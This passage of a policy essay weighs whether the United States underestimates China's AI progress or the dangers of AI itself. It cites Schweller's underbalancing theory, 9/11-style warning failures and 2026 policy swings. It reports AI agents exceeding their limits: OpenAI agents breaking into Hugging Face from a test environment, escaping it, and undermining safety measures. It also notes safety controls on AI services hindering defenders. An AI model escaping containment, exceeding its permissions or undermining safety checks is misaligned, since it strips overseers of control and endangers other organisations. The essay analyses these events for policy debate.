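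The danger added by racing affects the calculation because advocates of racing tend to stress how much the United States could lose. If racing added no danger, multiplying that loss by ten would cut the threshold from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, so almost any suspicion would justify acting. But if the disaster that a race might cause is also ten times as large, the threshold falls only from 30 per cent to 25.5 per cent, and it stays above 25 per cent however much the two losses grow in proportion.

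Racing may also make the threat more likely. Rendall and colleagues think China is not evidently racing to superintelligence now, but could feel compelled to if Americans act as though it were. With the same numbers and a 40 per cent chance that the threat is real, doing nothing has an expected loss of 40 and acting has one of 38, so acting is slightly better. If acting raises the chance to 45 per cent, its expected loss becomes 42, and doing nothing is better.

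Some people think racing would reduce the added danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that an American government would choose to use its lead that way.

The rule supports Belfield's point about information. When the chance that the threat is real is 30 per cent, acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. A government that could first find out for certain would act only if the threat was real, gaining 20 at a cost of 6. The information is therefore worth 4.2 on average, more than four times the direct cost of acting. But it is worth nothing to a government that will carry on whatever it learns, as the United States did in 1944 and 1961.

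The evidence needed to justify "taking China's AI seriously" also depends on the response. Reading Chinese technical papers takes little effort and provokes nobody, so it is worthwhile even if the threat is unlikely. Pooling industry with allies takes more. A crash programme to build superintelligence needs much stronger evidence than either, and a surprise like DeepSeek is not enough.

### Where China stands in late 2026

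Informed Americans mostly estimate that the best American models are six to nine months ahead of China's. In October, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put the lead at about six months in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), and added that the United States should not sacrifice safety to stay ahead. In November, Dan Wang estimated the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

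Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, also put the American lead at about six months on a mid-2026 podcast, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Her counterpart at Anthropic, Tarun Chhabra, said six to nine months. He thought the lead would be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies did not "distil" American models, which means asking a model large numbers of questions and training their own on its answers. Baker added that China has very talented researchers who would produce capable models anyway.

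The close agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Many people gave the same five-year estimate for the Soviet bomb for different reasons. Two of the four people who made the estimates above also work for companies that compete with Chinese developers and want the government to act against distillation.

Gaps in test scores look smaller and are shrinking faster. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures showing that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 per cent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are hard to interpret because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test. If one model gets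 97 out of 100 questions right and another gets 94, the gap is about 3 per cent, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

Chinese companies are also competing hard for users. Many of their best models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and they tend to be cheap. On the Freeman Spogli Institute podcast, Baker described open weights as a way to win market share, since customers who start with one company's model tend to stay. She also warned that some Chinese models readily carry out tasks that American laboratories work hard to prevent. Chhabra said the makers of the newest Chinese models were already struggling to meet demand because they lacked computing power.

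China appears to be much further behind the United States in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to measure the cooling equipment, estimated from this how much power the computers could use, and used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably there. They estimated that the site's computing capacity was equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much capacity.

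Estimates for the two countries as a whole, rather than for two buildings, also show the United States ahead. Wang puts American computing capacity at about seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine times. The gap in domestic chips is wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers make up some of the difference with smuggled Nvidia chips and rented data centres abroad.

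Someone who thinks the United States underestimates China can point to the scores, the demand for cheap Chinese models and a lag of only a few months despite years of export controls. Someone who thinks Americans exaggerate can point to the American advantage in chips. Both can be accurate, because the scores and the lag describe what Chinese models can do today. Computing power is a better guide to how many models a country can run at once, and perhaps to who will be ahead later. Parrack argues that as AI takes over more research, a country with more computing power will in effect have more researchers, so the United States could slow down without losing its lead. He considers ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computing power or American export controls collapsing.

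Chinese models can also become more dangerous even if they stay equally far behind American ones. Chhabra pointed out that once models are good enough at hacking, for instance, a Chinese model six months behind may be dangerous in absolute terms. An official worried about cyberattacks next year should therefore care more about what the model can do than about how it ranks.

### Whether China is an unappeasable aggressor

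None of these measurements shows that the United States is underbalancing in Schweller's sense, which requires an aggressor that cannot be appeased.

Several writers on each side of the AI debate think China is aggressive or at least very ambitious. The Cipher Brief's contributor writes that the Communist Party's main goal is to make China the leading global power. Even the Bulletin article, which warns against imaginary races, calls the party aggressive and a very real threat. Chhabra notes that Xi Jinping has devoted a Politburo session to AI, and expects China to subsidise its AI companies until they drive out competitors, as he says it has done in other industries.

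Scobell and He disagree. They think Beijing mainly wants to keep the party in power and the country united, and that it usually reacts to what it sees as American attempts to undermine both. They cite a May 2025 national security white paper that puts the party's rule first. They reject the idea that China has a detailed plan for world domination, though they do not consider it harmless, and they warn that assuming the worst could bring it about. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities.

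Scobell and He offer good evidence of how Chinese leaders see themselves, but a government that always believes it is reacting can still start a war. Taiwan is the obvious danger, since China's foreign minister has called it the "core of core issues" and Beijing blames the United States for preventing unification. China could be unappeasable over Taiwan and still have limited aims elsewhere. The public evidence supports serious concern about Taiwan much better than it supports the claim that China is racing to dominate the world through AI.

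Even if China meets the condition, American policy looks more confused than complacent. President Trump has said that whoever wins in AI wins altogether, yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Schweller would call this a lack of elite consensus about the remedy. A more accurate estimate of Chinese models would help, but people who agreed on the estimate could still disagree about whether to sell China the chips.

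## The argument that warnings about AI itself are being dismissed

Other writers worry that the United States is underestimating the threat from AI systems themselves, whoever builds them. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, makes this case in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). She argues that institutions take warning signs seriously only after they have learned from a catastrophe what the signs meant.

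### The comparison with 9/11

In the summer of 2001, American intelligence agencies received so many reports of a coming attack that George Tenet, the CIA director, described the system as "blinking red". A memo from Phoenix reported a suspicious number of people of interest at Arizona flight schools, and the agencies had intelligence that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country. Nobody put these reports together in a way that made the government act. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks called this a failure of imagination. Easterly sees the same pattern before the Challenger space shuttle explosion of 1986, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear meltdown of 2011.

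Her evidence about AI comes from several incidents in mid-2026 in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) did things their makers had not intended, including breaking into another company's systems. She thinks these incidents are easy to dismiss because none caused serious harm.

Easterly wants the federal government to convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of Chinese models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals is, and what the government should do if it is true. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more testing, convene an emergency response or alert the president. She says none of this needs a new agency or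 a new law.

The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* contains an earlier proposal for a permanent American warning office, on the grounds that busy decision-makers rarely have time to look for new problems. Easterly adds a fixed schedule and a named person who has to decide what to do.

The weak point is the question the council would ask, because a group that looks for the most dangerous story every week will probably find one. Officials in Friedman's survey tended to believe whatever statement they had to judge, and Cold War analysts who started from the worst case kept predicting attacks that never came. Easterly wants each assessment to include the evidence against each scenario, which would help. It would help more if members also wrote down a probability and a date, so that someone could later check how often they were wrong.

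### Warnings that came to nothing

Easterly's four disasters can't show how reliable warnings are, because she picked them knowing how they ended. For every Phoenix memo there may be hundreds of worrying memos that nobody remembers. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived. Easterly accepts that not every warning justifies drastic action, but she doesn't explain how to tell which ones do.

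How much a near miss should worry people depends on how often near misses occur in technologies that never cause a disaster. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10 per cent, and near misses precede nine in ten disasters. If six in ten harmless technologies also have near misses, seeing one should raise the estimate only to about 14 per cent. If only one in ten harmless technologies has them, seeing one should raise it to 50 per cent. Nobody knows how likely near misses would be if AI were harmless.

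The 2017 book *Warnings* offers 24 factors for judging whether to take a prediction seriously. A review from NDU Press (2017) picks out several, including that the event has never happened before, that decision-makers lack the expertise to understand the data, and that the person giving the warning is unpleasant. These factors explain well why people ignore warnings, but they apply to false warnings as well as true ones, and the book leaves the final judgement to the analyst.

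The sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on Challenger gives Easterly better support. Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail To* explains that NASA's engineers and managers saw problem after problem that did no immediate harm, and came to accept more each time. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. A run of harmless incidents can therefore make an organisation less careful, whether or not a disaster is coming.

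The AI incidents are also stronger evidence than the Phoenix memo in that the agents did break in, while the memo was a clue that somebody might be planning something. But they are weaker in that nobody has shown an AI system to have an intention comparable to that of al-Qaeda, which had already attacked American targets and wanted to do it again.

Easterly's own record is hard to judge. In May 2023 she was already warning that AI might be the "most powerful weapon of our time" and that there was not much time, according to IT Brew's *CISA chief Jen Easterly warns AI is outpacing US's ability to regulate* (2023). AI has become far more powerful since then, but "not much time" is no easier to check than Cold War forecasts that always put the danger five years away. Mueller's complaint about the memory of Pearl Harbor could also apply to 9/11, since people who lived through a missed warning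 may see signs of another everywhere.

Governments sometimes act before a catastrophe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* cites as a precedent the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988. Its release convinced people that somebody had to be in charge, and a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University was officially announced five weeks later. The team began with four part-time workers and took years to build up.

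### Slow adaptation and the evidence dilemma

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thinks the Pentagon has had enough warnings about AI. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025, he said the Pentagon was well aware of AI and that "what they need to do is to get out of bed".

He gave several reasons why it stays there. Officials put off dealing with today's AI because they expect AGI to change everything later. He had seen similar reasoning in the 1990s, when some military planners wanted to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat rather than vaccinate troops against anthrax. A Nobel laureate told them such a vaccine was a fantasy. The armed services also favour what they already do. The Army argues for land warfare and the Navy for sea warfare, but no separate service argues for cyber defence. And a private company that fails to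 adapt may go bankrupt, but the Navy doesn't face that pressure because the United States has only one.

His interviewer, Teddy Collins, who had helped write the Biden administration's memorandum on AI and national security, described a subtler problem. Officials would agree that AI was going to be a really big deal, but then predict only that it might make one particular process 30 per cent faster within 18 months.

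Danzig's argument only partly supports Easterly's. Easterly mainly wants the government to notice danger earlier, while Danzig wants it to adopt AI faster, partly because whoever first uses AI to repair their own software gains a large but temporary advantage over attackers.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the problem behind both complaints the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but good evidence about its risks takes time to gather. Governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Easterly replies that if the worst outcomes are preventable, they must be prevented before the evidence is complete. That is true, but people could have said the same before every false alarm, so the argument supports measures that are easy to reverse or that produce evidence better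 than it supports drastic ones.

### Underestimating capabilities and underestimating harm

People can underestimate what AI can do or how much harm it will cause. The officials Collins described underestimated what it can do, as did the Americans surprised by DeepSeek.

Someone may be wrong about capabilities and still be right about harm, or even exaggerate it. American forecasters expected the Soviet atomic bomb later than it came, but the Soviet Union never used one in war. British officials in the 1930s were right that Germany had bombers but greatly overestimated the damage they would do. Faster progress matters to safety because it leaves less time to prepare, but a forecast of harm also has to account for what defenders do.

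In June 2026, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI able to overwhelm the cyber defences of governments and businesses was months away, as Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. The following month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in supports the warning's prediction about AI capabilities, but it is weaker support for the prediction about defences because Hugging Face contained the intrusion.

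The security specialists Johnson (2026) interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* accept that the risks are real but say that well-established security controls can largely manage them.

### Hype and safety standards

Jon Lindsay, who studies cybersecurity and international relations at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks warnings about superintelligence are mostly hype. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he points out that AI companies and defence contractors gain from them. The companies attract investment by promising AGI, and the safety rules they ask for would make it harder for new companies to compete. The contractors benefit from the fear that China will win the AI race. Lindsay defines AGI as one system better than people at everything, and puts the chance of it at close to zero. He is more worried about military officers who rely too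 much on AI, wars that AI fails to win, and a financial crash when investors lose faith.

A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Companies can also profit from playing down danger, since safety rules cost money. Easterly's incidents don't depend on AGI, because ordinary 2026 agents caused them. Lindsay is more persuasive when he argues that dramatic dangers distract officials from less dramatic ones.

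In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute make a more technical criticism, contrasting AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop a way to decide how safe a nuclear plant had to be. Society first settles how much risk it will accept, and engineers must then prove that a particular system stays below that limit. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers still use numbers like this. For example, at the strictest of four common safety levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

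AI companies, by contrast, make promises such as not causing a "large-scale catastrophe", without specifying a number or a setting. Khlaaf and West argue that fears of an arms race and of human extinction have let the companies set their own limits and helped them sell the armed forces AI systems that would fail traditional tests. If they are right, talk of enormous future dangers has weakened protection against ordinary dangers that exist now.

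They are right that nobody has agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. The July incident also partly supports them, because a conventional safety engineer would have asked about the test environment's internet connection. According to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same start-up, which may have accidentally left that environment connected.

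But Khlaaf and West also treated claims that models might undermine safety measures as speculation, and models have since done so. Their preferred methods assess a system for a particular use, but these agents did damage during testing, before anyone had put them to use. Their claim that neural networks can't solve problems unlike those in their training data also looks weaker now that agents have worked out on their own how to get into another company's systems. Conventional engineering could have prevented the escape, but it would still need new ways to estimate how often an agent will try to escape.

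### Whether underbalancing applies to AI

People who say that governments are underestimating AI usually argue from history. Easterly uses 9/11, the title of the Small Wars Journal essay echoes Churchill's account of the 1930s, and a Council on Foreign Relations podcast from December 2026 is titled *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* Schweller's theory could explain why a government that sees a danger responds weakly, which these analogies do not.

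Schweller's definition of underbalancing doesn't fit AI well, because it requires an aggressor that cannot be appeased. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, described to Axios a scenario in which a group loses control of its AI agents, which then attack a water or food supply. In that scenario, nobody has decided to attack or could be appeased. The danger may also come from companies that the government wants to succeed. A closer parallel in Schweller's work is the weak regime that needs an army but fears it.

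His domestic explanations fit better. The American government did not simply dismiss the warnings, but its response was erratic. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, the Treasury Secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve held an urgent meeting with bank chiefs. In May the White House scrapped an order asking companies to submit new models for review, hours before President Trump was due to sign it, because he feared it would hold companies back. Trump then signed a similar order with a shorter review, as Easterly (2026) noted in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*. Less than two weeks later, according to Lawfare, a national security law site, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of June.

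This looks more like what Schweller calls a lack of elite consensus than a lack of power, since the government could stop two of the world's leading AI companies from offering their best models. Its ability to judge those models is less certain. CISA is one of three agencies responsible for setting up the tests, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third.

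The response to the Hugging Face break-in was also mixed. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action, and that the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it. But *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) quotes a post saying that when reporters asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the break-in had come up during a visit to Congress, the answer was "not really".

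Schweller's theory can help explain a weak response to AI, but it can't show that the response is too weak, because that depends on how dangerous AI is.

### Anthropic's training delay

A company can also respond too weakly to a danger it recognises. By mid-September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. EconoTimes' *Cyber attacks?* (2026) describes his concerns about cyberattacks, bioterrorism and swarms of AI agents. In a second part, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue.

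Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of good work on those could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. The delay looks weak as a way of slowing AI down, because one company can't do much to slow the industry if the others carry on. But by the cost rule in the previous section, a measure that prevents only a little harm can still be worthwhile if its drawbacks are small enough. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mostly on what Anthropic did with the time.

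The delay is also a counterexample to Easterly's claim that institutions wait for a disaster. Anthropic acted without one, though the delay it chose lasted weeks rather than years.

### When the two fears conflict

People who fear underestimating China usually want American companies to move faster, while people who fear underestimating AI usually want them to be more careful, so each side can accuse the other of ignoring a threat. The June review order was a compromise between these positions. Small Wars Journal attributes the review's voluntary status and short 30-day length to Trump's fear that too much regulation would hold the United States back against China.

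The same conflict appears in the debate over the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would require a way to shut down AI agents. Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, complained that none of the bills introduced so far had made the companies accountable. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, replied that compulsory kill switches would weaken American leadership in AI and endanger critical infrastructure. He compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for encryption with a built-in back door. An enemy could also use the government's switch to stop an agent.

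Caution can reduce safety directly. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, notes that Hugging Face's security team ran into safety controls on commercial AI services while investigating the break-in. He wants defenders to get the most capable models quickly.

Some measures, most clearly backups for essential services, are worth taking whether the threat is Chinese hackers, criminals or runaway AI agents. Small Wars Journal suggests that a major lapse in the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted fuel supplies to the East Coast, was the lack of a proper plan for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand. It recommends the American military's practice of having three fallbacks for every essential system.

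Better computer security has the same advantage. Nguyen argues in *Scaling Intelligence* that inspecting the security beneath American AI would allow the country to expand it with confidence. CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, suggests that competition authorities tell companies they may work together on alignment, which would also cause little delay. Easterly's council could also serve both purposes, since it would study Chinese models alongside American ones.

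Other proposals include something for each side. Ball (2026), writing with Ben Buchanan in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, complained that Washington lacked urgency. Ball had advised Trump's White House on AI, and Buchanan had advised Biden's. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), they recommended tighter export controls on advanced chips and mandatory safety audits for the most capable models. The chip controls help with safety only if American companies use some of their lead to be careful, which the audits might make them do.

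A deal in which both countries slowed down would address both fears most directly, but it would be hard to get. An article in Lawfare argues that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get an agreement. If Scobell and He are right that Beijing sees itself as reacting to American attempts to undermine it, such a threat could backfire.

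The 30-day review shows that the conflict can be smaller than it looks. The review delays a model's release, but the company can keep working on its next model while officials test the finished one. The review may therefore shorten the American lead, which is only six to nine months, by less than a month.
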